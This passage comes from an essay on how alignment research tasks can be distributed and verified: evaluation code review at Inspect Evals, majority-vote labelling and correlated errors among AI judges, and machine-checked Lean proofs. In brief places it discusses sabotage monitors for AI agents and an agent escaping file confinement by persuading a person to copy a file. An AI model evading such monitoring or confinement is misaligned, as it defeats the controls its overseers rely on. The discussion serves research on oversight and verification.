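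That decision is much harder to check. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review*, a set of instructions for AI reviewers, gives several examples of evaluations that run properly but mislead. One called "Compassion" might contain only questions about animal welfare during travel. Another might be meant to measure whether a model seeks power but contain only questions about power, with no tools or opportunity for the model to gain it. A third might test whether a model will reveal a password when no password exists. A model that complies has to invent one, which the scoring program may record as a leak. All three evaluations could pass their tests and reproduce a published score exactly.

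To find such problems, a reviewer has to work out what the evaluation is supposed to measure, read the questions, follow the scoring code, and compare all of it with the documentation's claims. AI can do a first pass, which is the purpose of the instructions. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a validity report with each new evaluation, and a human maintainer then reviewed the code. It is unclear how often an AI reviewer misses a serious problem, and finding out would require experts to judge the same evaluations.

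Inspect Evals avoided much of this work through its choice of evaluations. According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, the library gives priority to evaluations that come from a credible source and have published results for at least one leading model, and it generally turns down those that an individual designed and nobody else has published or adopted. It could accept code from strangers because it relied on researchers elsewhere to have judged the ideas. That is a reasonable division of work, but publication is weak evidence that an evaluation measures what its name suggests.

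Even with these restrictions, review took more time than the maintainers had. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, their funding proposal from autumn 2025, reported that maintenance was increasing as the project gained users and contributors, and that much of this work was reviewing pull requests. It also reported that the project had about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond within its own deadlines. Some users did not trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. Applicants for funding have a reason to emphasise a shortage, but what happened next is consistent with one.

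Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. *About the Register* explains that thorough quality checks on every submission created too much friction and did not scale. Software conflicts between more than 120 evaluations in one package were another reason. Contributors now keep their code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a public register. Programs check that each listing has the right format and points to an exact version of the code, and an AI reviewer checks that the code matches its description and is not malicious. Inspect Evals tells anyone who wants to register an evaluation that the standards for validity are no longer compulsory.

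The register saves the organisers time by leaving more of the verification to users, so several users may check the same evaluation. Inspect Evals plans to reduce this duplication by publishing information about quality beside each listing.

The project has since become more selective about changes to its existing code too. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, includes a notice that only pre-approved contributors may submit pull requests. Others can report faults and upload records of runs that demonstrate them. The notice gives no reason for the change. The restriction resembles the careful hiring at Ouchi's research laboratories, and the project that adopted it has a large automatic test suite.

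### Which alignment coding tasks pass

Bug fixes pass the test most clearly, provided that the reporter can reproduce the bug and a new test can confirm that it is fixed. New features for evaluation frameworks often pass too. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a contributor lists 56 pull requests merged over seven months into Inspect (the framework on which Inspect Evals runs) and related projects. They included support for more AI tools and a way to edit scores. This is encouraging, but maintainers who have merged 30 patches from one person know roughly what to expect from the next, which they wouldn't with patches from 30 strangers.

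The work of reimplementing a published evaluation can be distributed when reliable reference scores exist and the organisers are willing to accept the original design without checking it. Experience with Inspect Evals suggests that the gap in effort between writing the code and verifying it is smaller than the automatic tests make it look, because people have to investigate mismatched scores and keep the code working for years.

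Tests alone cannot verify new evaluations of deception or power seeking. The tests finish in minutes, but there is no earlier score to compare the evaluations with, and their value depends on an argument that they record the behaviour people are worried about. Tests are also not enough for software that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage, because the dangerous case may be one that nobody thought to test. Mistakes could also do serious harm, because organisations use evaluations from this library to test models before release, and a faulty one could help persuade them that a dangerous model is safe.

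Organisers can make such work easier to distribute by settling the design themselves and asking strangers only to implement it. But a design, unlike a test suite, may serve only one contribution. If the organisers spend 60 hours deciding what should count as deception and how to score it, and a stranger then saves them 20 hours of programming, the organisers have still done most of the work. Distributing the work is much more worthwhile when one design needs hundreds of separate test scenarios, because the same 60 hours then serve all of them.

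## Labels checked by repetition

Projects that collect labels usually have several people label each item, as the crater-marking project did, and accept the answer that most of them give. They do this because no test suite can check whether a circle on a picture of Mars follows the rim of a real crater, or whether an AI model's answer is harmful.

### Votes and known answers

Suppose that each labeller answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. If an odd number n of them vote, the probability that the majority is right is

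P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of labellers who answer correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. When q is 0.8 and three people vote, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people this rises to 94.2%, and with nine to 98.0%. But voting lowers accuracy when people are wrong more often than right. If q is 0.4 and five people vote, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

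Organisers therefore need to find out who is guessing, which they can do by mixing in items whose answers they already know. Somebody who guesses on ten yes-or-no items has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, while somebody who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. The organisers have to label these items themselves but can reuse them for every labeller. They also have to keep labellers from knowing which items these are, or labellers could take care over those and rush the rest.

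Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates without known answers. Their example was patient records, where the true facts may not be available. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It compares each labeller with those answers and tabulates the mistakes that person tends to make. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to labellers who make fewer mistakes, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

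The result can overturn a majority. Suppose the method estimates that one labeller is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first labeller calls an answer harmful and the other two call it safe. If harmful and safe answers are equally common, the chance that this one is harmful is about 89%. The tables also help with biased labellers, because a "safe" label from somebody who calls nearly everything harmful is strong evidence that the answer is safe.

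The calculation still assumes that, for a given true answer, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If most labellers make the same mistake, the method will rate the few who got the item right as unreliable.

### Who does the checking

If a label takes 30 seconds and is checked by collecting four more labels of the same item, checking takes two minutes, four times as long as production. Labelling distributes well, although it should be badly suited to distribution by a plain comparison of the two times, because contributors do the checking and the organiser's inequality includes only the organiser's time.

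For example, an organiser would need 83 hours to label 10,000 pictures alone. With five volunteers labelling each picture, the volunteers would spend 417 hours in total. If the organiser spends 30 hours on instructions, known-answer items and software, the project saves 53 hours of organiser time. With 100,000 pictures, it would save about 800 hours.

Volunteer computing uses the same arrangement, with computers in place of people. BOINC is a free platform that scientists use to send calculations to volunteers' home computers. Anderson (2018) explains in *BOINC* that these computers sometimes return wrong results because the hardware is faulty or the owner is cheating. If a project has no special way to check results, BOINC can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept their results if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and keeps sending it out until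 enough results match or it reaches a limit.

Repeating each calculation at least halves the computing capacity, but volunteers pay for the machines and the electricity. Anderson estimated that a typical large project costs the scientists about $100,000 a year, and that renting similar computing power from Amazon would cost $42 million. Even with its capacity halved, such a project would get its calculations for about a two-hundredth of the rental price.

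BOINC can also repeat less work for machines with a good record. It counts how many of a machine's results in a row have matched another machine's. Once the count passes a threshold, BOINC repeats only some of that machine's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. According to Anderson, this brings the number of runs per job close to one while keeping the error rate low. BOINC keeps a separate record for each version of a program on a machine, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics chip. A labelling project could likewise keep a separate record for each kind of task a person does, since somebody good at spotting insults may be poor at judging medical advice.

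These savings depend on contributors who stay long enough to build up a record. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2018) make this assumption explicit in *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, where they model an organiser who deals with the same workers for a long time. Their organiser also audits some answers directly, whereas BOINC relies only on repetition. Auditing takes the organiser's time, but it can catch a mistake that every contributor makes. Known-answer items are a kind of audit for which the organiser does the work in advance.

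### What the Clickworkers got right

NASA's Clickworkers project, in which volunteers marked craters on Mars, is one of the few early cases with published measurements. *Clickworkers results* (2001) reports over 1.9 million crater markings in six months. Benkler notes that one software engineer ran the project part-time, with occasional input from two scientists.

To measure quality, the project compared the volunteers' markings with those of Nadine Barlow, a geologist who had spent years cataloguing Martian craters. In ten small regions picked at random, the consensus of 200 volunteers was almost indistinguishable from her markings, and groups of five mostly came close to that consensus. The comparison was made by eye and with only one expert. Pranks did little damage. In 58 of more than half a million sessions, people filled the picture with concentric circles, once as an assignment for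 a college art class, and other volunteers outvoted them.

The volunteers used far more time than an expert would have. NASA Clickworkers' *Original Pilot Study (2000-2001)* puts their total at 14,000 hours by January 2002, for work that would normally take a scientist or graduate student months. If "months" means about 1,000 hours, the volunteers spent about fourteen times as long. Some of this time was unnecessary, and the project said that 200 people per region was probably overkill.

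Harder items gave worse results. Kanefsky, Barlow and Gulick, in *Can Distributed Volunteers Accomplish Massive Data Analysis Tasks?*, looked at 317 known craters in pictures that five volunteers had each examined. Of these craters, 85% were found by at least two volunteers, and nearly all the others were badly eroded. Using more volunteers helped. When ten people looked for 86 faint craters, 95% of the craters were found by at least two of them. But accepting any crater that two out of ten people report also makes it easier to accept craters that don't exist.

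The project also asked volunteers to classify craters as fresh, degraded or "ghost", which required more judgement. In Kanefsky and colleagues' published comparison, no answer received a two-thirds majority for 58 of 339 craters. In one group of 114 craters with similar features, volunteers settled on "fresh" for 38 and "degraded" for 45, but did not settle on an answer for the other 31. The software could at least report that the volunteers disagreed, so an expert could have reviewed only those craters.

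### When labellers make the same mistakes

Repetition does not reveal an error when labellers agree on the wrong answer. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several labellers share, and they can arise because some items are harder than others. Suppose labellers are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items and 35% of the time on the rest, which averages to 80%. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives 94.2% for a vote of five, but the true figure is 80.8%. A very large crowd would get all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong, so it would be right only 75% of the time, less often than a single labeller.

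Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

where r is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at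 most 11% of the gap.

Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but those people disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore come from reading the sentences consistently but differently from most people. But models also share errors when they choose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style and training did not remove the shared errors.

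Recruiting people doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may ask an AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 participants in summer 2025 from two websites where people do small paid tasks. Based on typing and pasting records, the researchers suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI. They couldn't confirm this, and their surveys asked for written answers, which tempt people to use AI more than ticking a box does. But every participant had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work, so a good record was not enough to keep AI users out. AI models also pass ordinary attention checks. If five labellers consult the same model, the organisers pay five times for one model's answer, and easy items with known answers won't reveal it.

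### Labels of harm

Alignment researchers use labels to test and train models. Labellers may decide whether an answer is harmful, or which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these preferences to train a second model to predict what people will like, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Price is seldom the main obstacle to repeating simple labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that a hate-speech label costs $0.083 from a person and about $0.001 from the AI model GPT-5.2. Five human labels for each of 10,000 comments would therefore cost about $4,150. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns opinions in text rather than alignment, three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example. Labels that need specialists cost more, and repeating them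 multiplies that cost.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, used two annotators on a sample of 500 prompts, because labelling every prompt twice would have taken 21,508 judgements. The two agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most prompts received the same label, and two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 69% of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was 0.82.

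Agreement can be higher still when the question is narrow. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used a written rubric to decide whether a model had refused a harmful request and whether its response was unsafe. Their kappas were 0.946 and 0.963. Agreement can be far lower on broader questions. The annotators for *DisaBench* (2026) judged whether AI responses were harmful to disabled people, and their kappa averaged 0.31 and was 0.09 for responses that might express pity. A fifth person then settled the disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, and that one person's decisions raised the measured rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%.

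Better instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long definitions of several kinds of harm, including one of over 300 lines for harassment. Three people using these definitions did not all agree on 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, a much broader category. For three AI models using the same definitions, the figures were 13.5 per 1,000 for hate speech and 84.2 for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep such long rules in mind and fall back on intuition. The people also shared some mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a neighbouring category and then not counting it under the one they were judging.

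The models may agree more partly because they share errors. Berlin and Swanda use agreement more carefully, by looking for conversations on which models from different companies disagree. Each disagreement may reveal a gap in the definition. AI drafts a correction, and a person decides whether to accept it. Much of the organisers' work then goes into the specification, which they can reuse for every later label.

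### Labels of preference

A longer definition doesn't help when two people understand the question but want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections in which several people had compared the same pairs of AI answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and traced most of them to taste or to an unclear request. For instance, some annotators wanted a full explanation of whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and others wanted a short one. If three out of five people prefer the long answer, a vote shouldn't be used to correct the other two, because they haven't made a mistake.

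Published agreement figures can hide this. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar cleaning raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Removing careless work is sensible, but the final number partly measures how much disagreement the researchers removed.

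Wang and colleagues also required relevant degrees for questions about science and work experience for questions about code. A crowd can't make up for missing expertise by voting, because its members are likely to find the same wrong answer convincing. Specialists can still check one another by labelling the same items, but each repeated label takes more of their scarce time. If only the organisers are qualified to label an item, distributing the work has no advantage.

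Harm ratings also vary with the person giving them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts, most of which were chosen as borderline cases. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings. Such traits explained only a small part of the variation, but a project that recruits a different crowd could get different labels.

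Some annotators rate the same item differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the PluriHarms ratings, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on about a third of the pairs of similar prompts. Some of those gaps reflect real differences in how harmful the prompts were. But the less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful on average, so their errors would not cancel out in a vote. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

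Known-answer items don't settle such questions either, because somebody has to choose the answers. When OpenAI researchers trained InstructGPT, an early model built on human feedback, they tended to turn away labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as a case in which labellers extend the designers' judgement. Checking labellers against the designers suits that aim well, but it would spoil a project meant to find out what the public thinks, because it removes people for disagreeing with the designers.

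Organisers can instead ask how opinion divides, which repeated labels measure well. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a collection with 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people, which lets researchers study how those people differ. Strangers can do nearly all of that work. If people split six to four, the developer still has to decide how the model should answer, however many labels are collected.

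## Proofs checked by computer

A mathematical proof should be easier to judge than a borderline harm rating, because it either has a gap or it doesn't, but checking it can still be too much for a panel of experts. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of cannonballs (about 74%). Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees reviewed the proof for years, until they were exhausted and quit. The full proof came out nearly eight years after submission.

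*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that even then the referees had not certified all of the proof. They had examined many claims in detail and found them essentially correct. But the proof relied on large computer calculations as well as a long text, and people could not reliably check every step.

Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check. The project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code, and the team finished it in 2014. A laptop can now check the main part in about five hours, although the largest calculation takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one that was more serious.

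Flyspeck was also a distributed project, with groups in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi and some independent contributors. The definitions and the statements of the lemmas (the smaller theorems on which the main one rests) served as the specification. Any formal proof of a lemma helped, Hales writes, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". To make this possible, the team broke long arguments into short lemmas and kept the chapters as independent as they could. Combining the contributions still took some work, because the project ended up with three slightly different libraries for handling lists.

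### What the kernel does

Flyspeck mainly used an older program called HOL Light, but Lean follows the same basic idea. A contributor states a theorem in Lean's language and then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an expression. Lean expands these commands into a chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from the definitions, the accepted axioms and the theorems it has already checked. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

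The kernel should reject a bad chain of steps even if the tactics have bugs or the proof came from a stranger or an AI system. The organiser doesn't have to understand the argument. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) report that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

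The kernel is also software, so there is some chance that it will accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers, is false. The proof was wrong and exploited a bug in the kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too. Two checkers can therefore make the same mistake, as two labellers can. Paulson adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

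Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with their own proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one, con-leche, which the AI model Claude wrote under close human supervision. Its proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Bugs in the software used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so there is a second version in another programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

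Breitner (2026), who supervised the work described in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest checks for both.

### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project, which gave up the Polymath model's reliance on moderators, shows what this kind of checking requires when many people contribute. The project studied laws of magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ∘ that combines any two of its elements into one, and a law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x∘y = y∘x. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of distinct laws among the 4,694 simplest, whether the first implies the second. There were 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942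 such questions. More than 50 contributors settled them all between September 2024 and April 2025, and some had no graduate training in mathematics or had never used Lean.

Few of the 22 million theorems needed a separate proof. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. With shortcuts like this, only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. A false implication needs a counterexample, and one magma can be a counterexample to many implications. A search through small magmas found 524 that together refuted over 13.6 million implications. By contrast, one refutation took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

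The contributors formalised 586,925 refutations as well as the 10,657 direct proofs. A moderator who spent one minute on each would have needed nearly 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs had real errors, so a minute each would not have been enough.

A contributor claimed a task by leaving a comment, and a program stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When the contributor submitted a proof, a server automatically compiled it and ran further checks. One of these looked for unapproved axioms, because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding an axiom that assumes it. The project also banned commands that rely on tools outside the kernel, and ran proofs through a second checker. In an earlier project, Terence Tao had tracked the tasks by hand. Automating the tracking gave the organisers more time to help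 contributors and review their work.

The maintainers still had to write the tasks, help people who were stuck, and review the definitions and theorem statements. They also had to look after the scripts around Lean, which the kernel does not check, including the programs that extend the formal results to all 22 million questions. Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers. Contributors built a theory of one kind of magma before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had it, and by then replacing their version was not worth the effort.

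Checking each proof took the organisers very little time, but setting up the project and fitting the pieces together took a lot. The organisers had also picked a problem that suited a crowd better than most mathematics does. It had a clear end point, people could work on its pieces separately, and many of the pieces were easy.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Lean has since checked a proof of a far more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 4,700 hours to read at one line per second.

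The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.

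On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels had accepted it by the following day, in a check that took five hours (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines for the five theorems in the release, which also cover a more general form of the hypothesis. Mathlib's statement of the original hypothesis is that, leaving aside the negative even numbers and 1, every complex number s for which the zeta function ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of ½.

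Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, Lean's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false without the condition that s is not 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, supplied the formal statement that Mathlib uses. Loeffler's first attempt left out the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem.

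The twenty lines also depend on the definitions they build on. The long and short proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Andrew Sutherland, who checked both, found that some of the lower-level definitions differ. He had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent, though few people would expect a problem. The certification was quick partly because Mathlib's contributors had spent years writing and reviewing definitions. In the inequality, that work is part of S, the setup cost, and thousands of other theorems share it.

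The checks did not show why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein began a guide in ordinary mathematical language, and the 22 November version was 265 pages long. It reduced the main step to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright. The lack of an explanation matters little to people who only want to use the theorem. It could matter more in alignment, where researchers may need to know why a result holds to judge whether it also applies to a different system.

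### Who writes the formal proof

A project that demands formal proofs moves most of the work of verification to the contributor. Flyspeck's 20 work-years went into making an existing proof explicit enough for a computer to check. The inequality leaves out contributors' time, so a project could pass the test and still attract nobody, because few people would be willing or able to do that much work.

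AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own papers. An organiser can now reasonably ask for a formal proof, a request that would have turned nearly everyone away five years ago.

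The proofs can be enormous, though, and checking them can take a lot of computing power. The Fermat proof was 13 million lines long. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. de Moura notes that people are now proposing libraries of over a billion lines, which the current way of running independent checkers can't handle.

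To build on the work it accepts, a project also needs compatible definitions and code that people can maintain. A kernel can reject a false lemma, but it can't detect that a new library for handling lists duplicates three existing ones. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

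### Whether the statement is the right one

Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

Someone trying to prove the statement would discover that mistake, because the statement is false. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, no case satisfies them, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and the contributor might believe they had solved the problem.

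An expert can usually catch such errors in a short statement that relies on well-tested definitions, but this is much harder when the definitions are new. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the most intricate of them. According to the same post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence, since most wrong versions of such a delicate theorem would be false, but it is an unusual way to check what a theorem means.

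The formal theorem may also differ from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the paper's main theorem.

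In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) go further and argue that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the language is ambiguous. They also show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof.

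How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true, even if the written proof takes a different route or contains a mistake. Flyspeck is similar, since it verified a heavily revised proof, and Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 version was free of errors. But an organiser who wants the written argument itself, perhaps to reuse its method, still has to check it. The general result about translation is also less of a problem in practice, because organisers need to agree on only one statement at a time, rather than have a program that can translate every possible text, and they can ask the author what an ambiguous phrase means.

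Anyone can propose a new problem for the benchmark behind lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* or submit a solution to an existing one. The organisers carefully review each new problem, while a program verifies the solutions.

### Alignment results with formal statements

Parts of alignment research already fit this arrangement, including the theory of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 and showed that, if both sides play perfectly, the judge can get correct answers to problems far too hard for it to solve alone. But an honest debater might need an unrealistic amount of computing power to play that well. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a version in which the honest side needs only moderately more computing than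 the calculation being debated, and the judge's work does not grow with the length of that calculation. Irving then wrote a proof of the main result in Lean.

Anyone could check a shorter proof of that theorem, or an extension of it to a new kind of debate, by running the kernel. But the theorem is about a mathematical model that represents human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes to each question with a fixed probability. The theorem also assumes that small errors in those probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. Real judges get tired and may answer the same question differently if somebody rewords it. If an AI system learned to choose misleading wording, these assumptions would no longer hold, although the theorem would still be true.

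The theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, the honest debater will probably win". Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Experiments would have to test whether they hold for a particular group of judges and a particular AI system, and some of this may be hard to test before the systems are more capable than the judges.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has tried to turn some of its questions into estimation problems. If a neural network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs would almost certainly miss the problem, so the centre looks for ways to estimate the probability from the network's internal structure. A contributor could offer a method and a formal proof that the method's error stays below a certain bound. The proof would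 have to specify how the inputs are distributed and what counts as a catastrophic output. The bound may be useless if the network later receives inputs of a different kind.

The centre has also published a conjecture about random circuits, which are simple networks of logical operations. Roughly, if a circuit has a certain property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit, there should be a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. A proof or disproof would be easy to accept from a stranger. It takes much more judgement to decide what the answer would imply about neural networks, which are trained rather than random.

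Proofs about software apply more directly, because the theorem is about the program that people will run. De Moura's talk slides, *Lean* (2026), describe an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, into the Lean language. The system then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This is a strong guarantee, since no set of tests could cover every possible file, but a program that left files unchanged could also satisfy it. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which gives some evidence about behavior the theorem doesn't cover.

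Researchers could ask strangers for similar proofs about software that confines AI agents, such as a proof that an agent can't write to any file outside one folder. They would have to decide whether that is the right restriction, and they would be relying on the operating system and hardware to behave as the proof assumes. The theorem would still hold if an agent persuaded a person to copy a file for it.

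Proofs in all of these areas can be distributed when the organisers supply the definitions, because many lemmas can use the same formal model of debate, just as many test scenarios can use the same evaluation design. If each contributor submits a new model that takes ten hours to assess, the organisers need 1,000 hours for 100 submissions, even if the kernel accepts every proof immediately.

### Does formalising only move the judgement?

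A sceptic could say that this doesn't make the difficult part of alignment any easier. People disagree about what it means for an AI system to be honest or under control. Once someone has chosen a formal definition, people will disagree about whether it is the right one, which Lean cannot check. A machine-checked proof might even make things worse by giving authority to a definition that few people have examined.

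The best reply is that the judgement becomes much smaller and easier to share. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read about twenty lines and the definitions beneath them instead of 17 million lines. They could reuse definitions that others had vetted, and every later theorem about the zeta function will benefit from the same work. In an ordinary essay, an author can use "honest" in one sense on page 2 and in another on page 9, and each reader has to notice the change.

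Formal definitions are also easier to test. Artificial Wasteland removed conditions from the theorem statements and used Lean to prove what changed. Critics of a definition of "safe" could look for an obviously dangerous system that satisfies it. Lean's kernel would confirm that the system fits the definition, and the organisers would only have to agree that it is dangerous. Strangers could do most of this work, and one good counterexample might save the organisers months of building on a bad definition.

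The reply works best when people already know what they mean. Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for over a century before anyone wrote it in Lean, so an expert could recognise a mismatch. Researchers have not agreed on what it would mean for a very capable AI system to be under human control. A counterexample can show that a definition is wrong, but if strangers fail to find one, the organisers still have to decide whether the definition covers the dangers they care about. For much of alignment theory, writing a good definition may be most of the research, and no kernel can check whether a definition is good.

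## Methods and findings checked by experiment

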